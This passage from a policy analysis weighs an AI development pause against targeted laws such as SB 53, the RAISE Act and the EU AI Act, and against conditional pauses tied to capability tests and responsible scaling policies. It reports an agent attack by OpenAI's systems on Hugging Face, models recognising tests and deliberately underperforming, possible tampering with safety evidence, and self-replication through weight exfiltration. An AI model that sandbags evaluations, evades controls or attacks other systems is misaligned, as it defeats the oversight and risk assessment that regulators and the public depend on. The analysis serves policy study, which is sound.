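- OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. According to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Amodei said that this attack and AI's growing role in improving itself had convinced him.
- More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had asked for the means to slow down in July, well before Sanders proposed the ban.
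- The researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027.
- Data centres were unpopular, and the midterm elections were 51 days away.

Hassabis and Amodei had also spoken favourably of a coordinated slowdown in January and February, before Sanders introduced either bill. The campaign may have affected when the companies spoke and how far they went, but they would probably have moved in this direction without it. The same events make it hard to tell whether the campaign harmed milder rules. Those rules had more support in September than in March, so any harm was smaller than the effect of the July attack and everything that followed. They might have gained even more support without a pause bill for opponents to criticise.

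Events since September give Shah's worry some support. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, a burdensome commitment that outsiders can check. Yet White reports that Anthropic had recently decided not to submit its latest Mythos model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for government, and said that otherwise their statements were a bid for favourable regulation or an election stunt. Anthropic later delayed its next model, which partly answers that challenge.

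### What the public wants

Sanders returned to the subject in a Senate speech in early December and said that Congress should listen to the American people. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites two polls alongside the speech. Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, and Politico found that about two in three saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Neither figure measures support for a pause, since people can fear a technology and still prefer to regulate it.

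Public support for a pause depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question. In April 2023 YouGov told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. About 69 percent supported it and 13 percent opposed it. The same month the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and estimated support for a pause at 51 percent, with 25 percent opposed. It also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 70 percent said yes.

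In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64 percent thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until it is proven safe and controllable, and only 5 percent favoured fast, unregulated development. The 64 percent includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superhuman AI once it met that condition. Strict licensing might satisfy some of the people in the second group.

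All three surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face, and none made people choose between a pause and milder rules. They also show little about how much people care. Votes are better evidence of that, and in November 2026 Americans passed 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Giella. But those votes were about local building, and someone who wants a data centre kept out of their own county may not mind one being built in the next.

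## What does targeted regulation do, and what does it miss?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already have targeted laws regulating frontier AI developers, and members of the U.S. Congress have drafted federal legislation. None of these laws lets an official halt a training run because the model might be dangerous, and only the EU's lets a regulator take a dangerous model off the market.

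### The rules so far

California's SB 53, which the other American laws largely follow, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), most of the duties fall on large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million a year. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, secures its models' weights, and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

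The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

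Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. The law does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk, so a company that promises little in its framework can comply easily. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the approach is "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

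New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The technology industry objected, and the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December required less of developers, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Further amendments in March 2026 brought the act into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

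The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without first filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's owners, offices and contacts, not the safety of its models, so the requirement does not amount to a safety licence. The extra fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

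New York is still building the offices that will enforce the RAISE Act. Spangler (2026) reported in September that the state's AI oversight office had its first full-time hire (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, about six weeks before developers have to register (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires independent audits.

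The EU's AI Act is stricter. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. A company that puts such a model on the European market must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the company if it refuses. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could owe up to $600 million.

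The U.S. government relies on voluntary cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells the National Security Agency to decide which models have especially advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But officials evidently have other powers, since the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models that month.

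Two days after Trump signed the order, three House Republicans and three House Democrats released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its lead sponsors were Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. They wanted comments before formally introducing it, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. The research group LawAI reports that news of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cybersecurity persuaded Trahan.

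The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would put much of the state laws into federal law and add an independent audit every six months. Licensed auditors would see unredacted documents and judge both whether a company had followed the rules and whether its precautions were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. Attorneys general could also ask courts for injunctions, but these would only force companies to carry out their duties under the act, which do not include proving that a model is safe before releasing it.

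In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws since at least December 2025, when the president signed an executive order on the subject, according to Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI*. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. State laws therefore remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

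| Rule | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Power to stop training or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but with 72 hours to report; register with the state | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None on safety grounds |
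| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Models on the EU market, presumptively above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate, reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Developers who volunteer | Up to 30 days' early access for the government | None | None |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $50 million in revenue, with more duties for large ones | Framework, incident reports, six-monthly audits | $1 million per violation per day | Injunctions against breaches of the act |

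### Why start with disclosure?

In October 2024 Anthropic published *The Case for Targeted Regulation*, which urged governments to pass narrow AI rules within 18 months. It warned that governments that waited might rush through a law that slowed progress without preventing harm. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains why the company asked only for transparency at the time. AI looked likely to become dangerous, but nobody knew exactly how, or how best to test for it. Detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most serious risks. If developers had to disclose their tests and report incidents, legislators could use that evidence to write better rules later.

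Targeted rules also avoid some of the problems of a pause. A security rule costs a company little beyond the better security itself, and it works without a treaty. If American companies protect their models from theft, everyone is safer even if no other country passes the same law.

Legislators can tighten these rules as they learn more. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. New York's oversight office can add some reporting requirements itself, and Spangler reports that Hochul raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch". But California's department can only make recommendations, whereas members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten its limits themselves.

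Leicht proposes building up regulation this way in three steps. Governments would begin with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, and hire people who can use the information. Next they would create a closely supervised market for independent assessors, who would check whether companies keep their promises. The assessors' findings would then show where "surgical" interventions were needed. California and New York have taken the first step. Illinois has begun the second, which the draft federal act would take further.

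By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence justified binding rules. He wanted to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable, and the rules would include protections against political favouritism.

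OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. Khan (2026) examined it in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The proposal would require companies to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing body, before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would delay companies a little and prevent almost nothing.

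Leicht expected the plan for building up rules in stages to take "months to years", and Amodei worried that governments' early measures were already at least a year behind the technology. Legislators have also weakened targeted rules. California's first bill failed, and New York dropped its ban on risky releases before its law took effect. Leicht expects bargaining to strip the most useful safety provisions from a pause, but this has already happened to targeted regulation.

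### Theft, misuse and loss of control

Three kinds of failure show how much protection the laws offer: someone steals a model, someone misuses a released model, or a company loses control of a model it is using internally. The next table covers the state laws and the EU act.

| Danger | Duties beforehand | Reports afterwards | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model | States: describe security measures and follow them. EU: adequate protection | States: only if the theft leads to death or injury | Nobody can recall a copied model |
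| Misuse after release | Published risk assessments; in the EU, also measures to reduce the risk | If the harm is serious enough | The European Commission, within the EU |
| Loss of control in internal use | States: a plan for managing the risk and regular confidential summaries | States: after death or injury, or certain kinds of deception | No regulator |

California's and New York's laws require a developer to report the theft of a model only if the theft leads to injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model, the service might use it for months before anyone was hurt and the developer had to report the theft. The draft federal act could close this gap because it does not make reporting depend on actual harm. Amodei's plan would do more to prevent theft, because it would require strong security and regular tests in which people try to break in.

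The laws deal best with misuse after release, because many of their duties apply when a company puts a model on the market. The executive order also helps, because if hospitals and banks get early access to a model that is good at finding security flaws, they can fix their software before criminals get it. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, but this achieves little once the weights are public.

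Even so, California's definition leaves out some obvious kinds of misuse. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack closely directed by a human hacker doesn't count, however much damage it does. The threshold of $1 billion in a single incident also excludes many smaller attacks. A hundred attacks that each did $20 million of damage would total $2 billion, but none would meet the threshold. The draft federal act drops the single-incident requirement.

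Many pause advocates worry most about losing control of a model during internal use, and the laws cover this danger least. SB 53 does more than a rule limited to releases would, because it requires companies to plan for models that get around oversight. State officials may read in a confidential summary that a company's agents are becoming hard to control, but they cannot order the company to stop using them. Amodei's June plan might not help either, because it would let the government block deployment, and both state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to someone outside the company.

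Nobody was hurt in the July attack on Hugging Face, so an incident like it might meet California's definition only if the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls and had materially increased the risk of catastrophe. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds a similar problem in Europe. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, but property seems to mean physical objects, so the attack would not have to be reported under it. The Commission has tried to work around this with guidelines that address cybersecurity.

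When agents attack another company, that company may notice. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own network, outsiders might have had to rely entirely on OpenAI to tell them what had happened.

The American rules' compute threshold makes them weaker against all three dangers, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would cover more of these models.

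### Dangers that nobody can measure

Pause advocates object that legislators can write rules only for dangers they understand, and the worst danger may be one they don't understand. The first year of SB 53 gives this objection some support. Legislators knew that a model might escape control, but they mostly expected a serious incident to involve death or injury. Ten months after the governor signed the law, a large group of agents did something alarming that the law's definitions did not clearly cover.

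Stronger rules have the same problem. Khan notes that two of the four risk categories in OpenAI's plan, loss of control and AI that improves itself, have no accepted method of measurement. Amodei's plan relies on tests for much the same dangers. An aviation regulator can refuse to certify an aircraft because engineers know how much stress a wing has to withstand. An AI regulator with the power to block a release would not know what test result to require for loss of control. Blocking every model it was unsure about would be close to a general pause, and approving those models would give the public little assurance that they were safe.

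Aviation regulators also learned much of what they know by investigating crashes, each of which killed hundreds of people at most. Regulators could learn about AI the same way only if small failures come before very large ones and companies have to report them. The attack on Hugging Face was one such small failure, and legislators could respond by requiring reports of dangerous behaviour even when it causes no harm. Targeted regulation therefore works best if AI becomes dangerous gradually and visibly. It offers little protection against a model that behaves well until it can cause a catastrophe.

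Amodei partly accepted this objection. He wrote in June that the most powerful AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need tougher measures, but he did not want to legislate for that in advance. Three months later he was calling for slower development, which suggests that a plan to regulate in stages can quickly become outdated.

### Who pays for the rules?

Many in the industry think even these rules go too far. Some critics would rather regulate how people use AI than how companies build it, because they fear that rules on models would bring burdensome licences and technical standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this fear but warns that rules on use can be just as onerous, and often more so. Rules on use would also do little about theft or loss of control, which can happen before a model has any customers.

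So far the burden looks light. California's legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mainly requires them to continue and to be truthful. That keeps costs down, but it also means the law changes less of what developers do. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a growing consensus around published safety frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state regulation.

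Audits and tests before release would cost more, and Khan compares them to a "tollbooth" that a startup must pass to reach the frontier. How much these costs protect existing companies depends on where legislators set the threshold. If an hour on an H100 chip costs about $2, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs roughly $140 million, and a hypothetical $5 million audit would add less than 4 percent. At a threshold of 10²⁵, the smallest run covered would cost about $14 million, and the same audit would add more than a third. The lower threshold that Anthropic recommends would close an important gap, but it would also make the industry's complaint more reasonable.

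Legislators could exempt companies with low revenue, as California's SB 53 does for most of its duties. But then a small company could build a dangerous model without an audit. The law's findings acknowledge that smaller companies' models may one day pose serious risks and require another law.

The large developers could also gain too much influence over their regulator. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop its testing methods with the companies it will test. Khan thinks the government could acquire the expertise to do the testing itself, and that this might be faster and more independent than licensing a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess.

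OpenAI's plan would also replace the state laws with a single federal system to give companies more certainty. Khan worries mainly about the timing, because Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, but CAISI might need years to develop tests for loss of control. Until then, companies would be subject to neither the state laws nor working federal rules. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI is ready to test models.

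## How would a conditional pause work?

Under a conditional pause, a developer would stop work on more capable models when a test put a model over a threshold set in advance. Work would resume once the developer had the safeguards for that level, and a developer that already had them would not have to stop. This would give officials a new power, since no American law lets them stop a training run on the grounds that the model might be dangerous.

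### From a test result to a halt

One dangerous capability is self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human help. Shah, the Google DeepMind researcher who opposed public campaigns for a pause, used it as an example in 2023, with an illustrative threshold of doing 80 percent of the subtasks involved with 80 percent reliability. If evaluators divided self-replication into ten subtasks, such as earning money online, renting a server and copying the model's weights to it, the developer would have to stop once its model could do eight of them, succeeding at each in at least four out of five attempts.

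A model at that threshold can't yet replicate, because it still fails at two of the steps. Even if it could do all ten with 80 percent reliability, it would complete the whole sequence only 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or about 11 percent. The developer needs this margin because tests are imperfect and models keep improving. A threshold *T* gives warning before a model reaches the dangerous level *D* only if

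*T* + *e* + *g* < *D*,

where *e* is the amount by which testers underestimate the model and *g* is how much it improves before the next test.

Testing more often makes *g* smaller. To make *e* smaller, testers have to try hard to get the model to succeed. The evaluators who helped Anthropic draft its first thresholds wanted testers to give the model useful tools, train it on similar tasks and spend about $1,000 on computing for each task. They also wanted to count a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten. This is less generous than it may sound, because a model with that success rate has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

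Once the model is over the threshold, the developer has to show that the model won't replicate itself. The developer could present evidence that the model would not try, but researchers don't yet have good tests for that. The developer could also show that its safeguards would hold even if the model did try. For example, it could limit how much data can leave its servers, so that nobody could copy the weights out unnoticed, and ask an outside team to try to get around the limit. If the team failed, development could resume until the model reached the next threshold.

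A researcher at Redwood Research argued in 2023 that safeguards of this second kind were much closer to being ready. He thought they might keep the annual risk from roughly human-level systems between 1 and 5 percent, which he called barely acceptable. The safeguards would be less reassuring for systems much smarter than the people guarding them.

### Why wait for a trigger?

Hubinger complained that calls for a general pause were vague. His alternative was responsible scaling policies (RSPs), which he called "pauses done right" in 2023. He thought that even people who want a permanent stop should work through RSPs, by pressing for conditions that developers could practically never meet.

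Shah made a fuller case that year for a conditional pause, which he preferred to a temporary ban on models more powerful than GPT-4. He argued that safety researchers would have stronger models to study by the time a pause began, and that companies and governments would have more experience of how people use and misuse AI. He also argued that more people would support the rule, since most can agree not to build something that tests show is very dangerous, and nobody would have to give up work already under way.

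Shah also thought, with less confidence, that waiting might produce a longer halt, because people would become more willing to stop, and to keep the halt in place, as evidence of danger built up. Events since then partly support him. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 helped persuade company leaders to call for slower development, which almost none of them wanted in 2023. But by early December it had not led any government to impose a halt.

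Shah listed three advantages of an unconditional pause. It is easier to explain, which matters a lot in a public campaign where people may hear about five words. It is also harder to game, and there is less risk of missing the moment when a model becomes dangerous. Shah thought a conditional pause with a low threshold could make that last risk tiny. He also didn't expect the leading companies to game the rules in the short term, because they seemed to care at least a little about safety. He cited OpenAI's promise of a large research effort on aligning superintelligence, but OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in 2024, which weakens his case for trusting the companies.

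### How companies could stop together

If only the company with the failed test stops, its rivals may soon build a model with the same capability. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a scheme in five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and stops publishing related research.
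3. Other developers learn of the result and stop the same kinds of work.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the halt.

Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use, which they can't do if they have published the weights. The scheme therefore requires them to keep the weights of frontier models private.

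The scope of a conditional pause depends largely on what counts as a "similar" model, which Alaga and Schuett left open. If the definition is narrow, a rival could continue after changing a few details of its design. A very broad definition would let a single failed test stop the whole industry, which would be close to a general pause.

They described four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has the power to enforce it.

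| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when to resume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | Developers can ignore it |
| Contract between developers | The other developers | Developers together | May break competition law |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power |
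| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Slow to pass, and companies may weaken it |

Alaga and Schuett thought the law should eventually require developers to pause, and that until then the most promising approach was for developers to share an auditor. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But agreeing with that principle is much easier than giving an auditor the right to halt a product worth billions of dollars.

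The main legal obstacle is competition law. When competitors agree to hold back a product, they look like a cartel, even if their motive is safety. European Union law voids anticompetitive agreements between companies, and the Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade in the United States. US courts may not accept the public benefit as a defence. Each developer could instead make its own promise to pause, and a shared auditor could tell the others about a failed test so that the companies would not have to discuss it. Alaga and Schuett were not competition lawyers and recommended getting a legal opinion. Legislators could also grant an exemption, as they have in other industries.

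A conditional pause also faces practical obstacles. A company could break its contract and pay the damages, so the penalties would have to be large, perhaps a share of revenue. It could also have one model audited and release another. The version of GPT-4 that outside evaluators examined before the 2023 release was not the final one. To prevent this, an auditor could compute a short code from the audited model's weights, which would change if the weights did. The cloud provider could then check that the model it is running produces the same code.

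Companies could also abuse the halt. The leader might fake a failed test to delay its rivals, and a company that had fallen behind might welcome a false alarm as a chance to catch up. Open testing and whistleblower protection would make such abuse harder.

### A treaty with a trigger

Governments could instead agree on what would trigger a pause. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would leave the decision to national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Training compute would determine only which models they test. If a model exceeded a compute threshold that the institutes set and revise, its developer would have to let them test it at intervals during training. If they found the risk unacceptable, the developer's home country would have to halt development.

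Developers above the threshold would also face audits of their security and management. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used, and inspectors could visit data centres. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it could work only if the United States and China joined. Some other proposals would let a joint international laboratory build models that nobody else may build, but Scholefield and colleagues would not.

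This treaty would require governments to give up less at the start than MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban large training runs outright. Governments could sign it while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is, as long as they trusted the institutes to judge. But that trust would be hard to establish. An American institute might be reluctant to halt an American company based on Chinese testers' findings, and the Chinese government would have the same worry about American testers. The institutes also have little power now. The American one relies on voluntary cooperation, and Anthropic recently decided not to submit its latest Mythos model to the British one.

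The treaty's central rule also has a gap. The institutes are supposed to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the rule requires a halt when they determine that it does. Testers may be unable to establish either. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below a stated level. They cite the American nuclear regulator's goal that damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Nuclear engineers can estimate that frequency from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable data for loss of control.

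### What became of the voluntary version

Anthropic was the first company to adopt a responsible scaling policy, and has rewritten it several times. In the first version, from September 2023, it measured the risk from its models against a world without other advanced AI. It wrote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have had to consult governments before using the exception.

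The second version, from October 2024, had a wider exception. If another developer had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, and its conduct posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards, because Anthropic's models would add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the risk and push for regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

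Karnofsky, who had helped to invent these policies and joined Anthropic in January 2025, gave a different account in an interview recorded that July, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*. He said many people had understood the policies as promises to stop regardless of what competitors did, but "that was never the intent". He had wanted the policies to push companies to develop safeguards faster and to give regulators a model to work from. He also thought companies had made some promises they would not keep, and that the next policies should "get rid of some of this unilateral pause stuff".

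The documents only partly support Karnofsky. METR, the evaluation group that developed the idea with him, recommended in 2023 that companies allow themselves to continue if reckless rivals were racing ahead, provided they told their staff, their board and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy was much stricter. One critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Karnofsky may be right about what he intended, but readers of Anthropic's 2023 policy had good reason to expect the company to stop even if its rivals did not.

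Anthropic dropped that expectation on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company planned to do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said Anthropic could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Firstpost reported.

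The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, such a declaration could have meant very expensive safeguards or a halt. Karnofsky made the same point about his own work on the policy. This is a serious problem for any conditional pause in which the developer decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold.

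According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Meeting the security requirements by then would have meant stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost to a stop. He denied that a sudden increase in risk had prompted the change, and said he would have liked to make it sooner. But the timing suggests that such a promise is weak. Hubinger had liked such rules partly because they cost companies only future profits, but that also meant nobody could tell whether a company would keep its promise until the thresholds came close.

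In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi treated the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had dropped a commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky replied to critics that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change a lot, and that a promise nobody would keep did little good.

The policies did achieve some things. Anthropic expanded its security team soon after adopting the first policy. Karnofsky also credits the policy with much stronger protection against jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules, at least for questions about biological and chemical weapons. Both were difficult but achievable goals. The evidence so far shows that a voluntary threshold can make a company finish its safeguards faster, but not that it can make a company stop development.

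Greenblatt, who in 2023 had ranked good responsible scaling policies above a weak pause, came to a similar view at the start of 2025. He thought the phrase "pauses done right" was wrong for voluntary policies but could be roughly right for policies imposed through international regulation. He thought it unlikely that even 80 percent of companies would adopt a reasonable policy if powerful AI arrived soon. Hubinger wrote in 2026 that his hopes had always depended on governments turning the policies into law, which by then he considered extremely unlikely.

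The closest thing to a law requiring a conditional pause is in Europe. Companies can comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice, under which they should continue developing a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The code therefore sets out a conditional pause, but each company makes the first judgement about its own model.

Anthropic still says it will follow its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Karnofsky expected little from this commitment, because a company can rarely know how well its rivals protect their models. A shared auditor could give Anthropic the confidence it needs. Karnofsky had also argued that some rivals would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. That argument is weaker now that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have publicly backed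 a slowdown, although none of them has promised to stop after a failed test.

### Can tests still trigger a halt?

Even a legally binding trigger works only if the test behind it is good. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), Anthropic wrote that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It now asks for a strong overall argument that a model is safe. This is more flexible than a fixed test, but a conditional pause was supposed to settle in advance what would count as danger, so that a company under commercial pressure could not argue its way out of pausing.

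**Unknown dangers.** Testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. One reader of Hubinger's 2023 essay wanted developers to stop unless they could pass every test and also show that there were no catastrophic problems nobody had imagined. Hubinger shared the worry and hoped that tests of developers' understanding would address it, but those tests do not exist yet. He thought that, in the meantime, measuring a few dangerous capabilities would give warning of the others because most of them rise together.

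Another reader pointed out that this would stop being true once companies trained their models to do badly on the capabilities in the test. The attack on Hugging Face took a large group of agents working together, which suggests that testing one model at a time could also easily miss what a thousand copies would do.

Models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a model that wanted to avoid a pause could deliberately do badly on the test. Anthropic expects to be able to make a strong case that its models won't sabotage its work, but offers no guarantee, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". It adds that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, people will have to consider whether those systems have tampered with the evidence.

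Testers can respond by training a model on the task, which makes it harder for the model to hide what it can do. They can also assume the worst about its abilities and test the safeguards instead. This second approach works well while people can still build safeguards that a hostile model could not beat, but it is expensive because the developer needs strong safeguards for every model it can't clear.

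A developer can game the tests by training its model on the questions or by testing it half-heartedly. Keeping the questions secret, using outside auditors, and letting them examine the model's internal workings would all help. Scholefield and colleagues want public bodies to have that access. These remedies depend little on the state of the science, so governments could adopt them now.

**Moving thresholds.** Whoever sets a threshold can change it when a model gets close. Anthropic revised two of its most important ones between February and July 2026:

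| Threshold | Version 3.0, February | Version 3.4, July |
|---|---|---|
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Significant help for teams such as a moderately funded one with expert backing | Able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, for a well-funded team |
| Damage those weapons could do | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
| Automated AI research | Could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation |

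The changes loosen the thresholds in some ways and tighten them in others. A model now has to provide more help before it crosses the weapons threshold, but the weapons do not have to be as destructive. The new definition of automated research is more precise, which makes it harder to dispute later. Karnofsky defends revisions on the grounds that companies learn from experience and should correct badly chosen thresholds. That is reasonable, but a company that wanted to avoid stopping would say the same thing. Under the treaty, the institutes would set the thresholds, which would remove the conflict of interest while still allowing revisions.

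Moving the threshold now makes less difference to Anthropic's plans at the highest level. For automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case for safety, but it wrote in February that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level" of such advanced AI.

One problem with a conditional pause is that the evidence needed to trigger it can come too late. The original hope was that tests would give a clear signal some time before a catastrophe, but Anthropic's biology tests have given much less clear results. In May 2025 the company introduced stronger protections because it could no longer show convincingly that its model would not help novices produce weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concluded that it had been a mistake to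 expect a single line between safe and dangerous.

A conditional pause seems to have two possible thresholds, with a wide range of uncertain cases between them. A model crosses the first when its developer can no longer rule out serious danger, and the second when the evidence of danger is strong enough to persuade skeptics. Pausing at the first would be early but might look like an overreaction, while pausing at the second would have public support but might come after the harm had begun.

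Scholefield and colleagues describe two answers to this. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers a halt is justified, such as a trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would make developers prove that their models are safe. The trial that Karnofsky described suggests that, under the first approach, even an expensive experiment may settle little. The second approach would stop development throughout the grey zone. If most future models fall into that zone, a conditional pause on those terms would be hard to distinguish from a general one.

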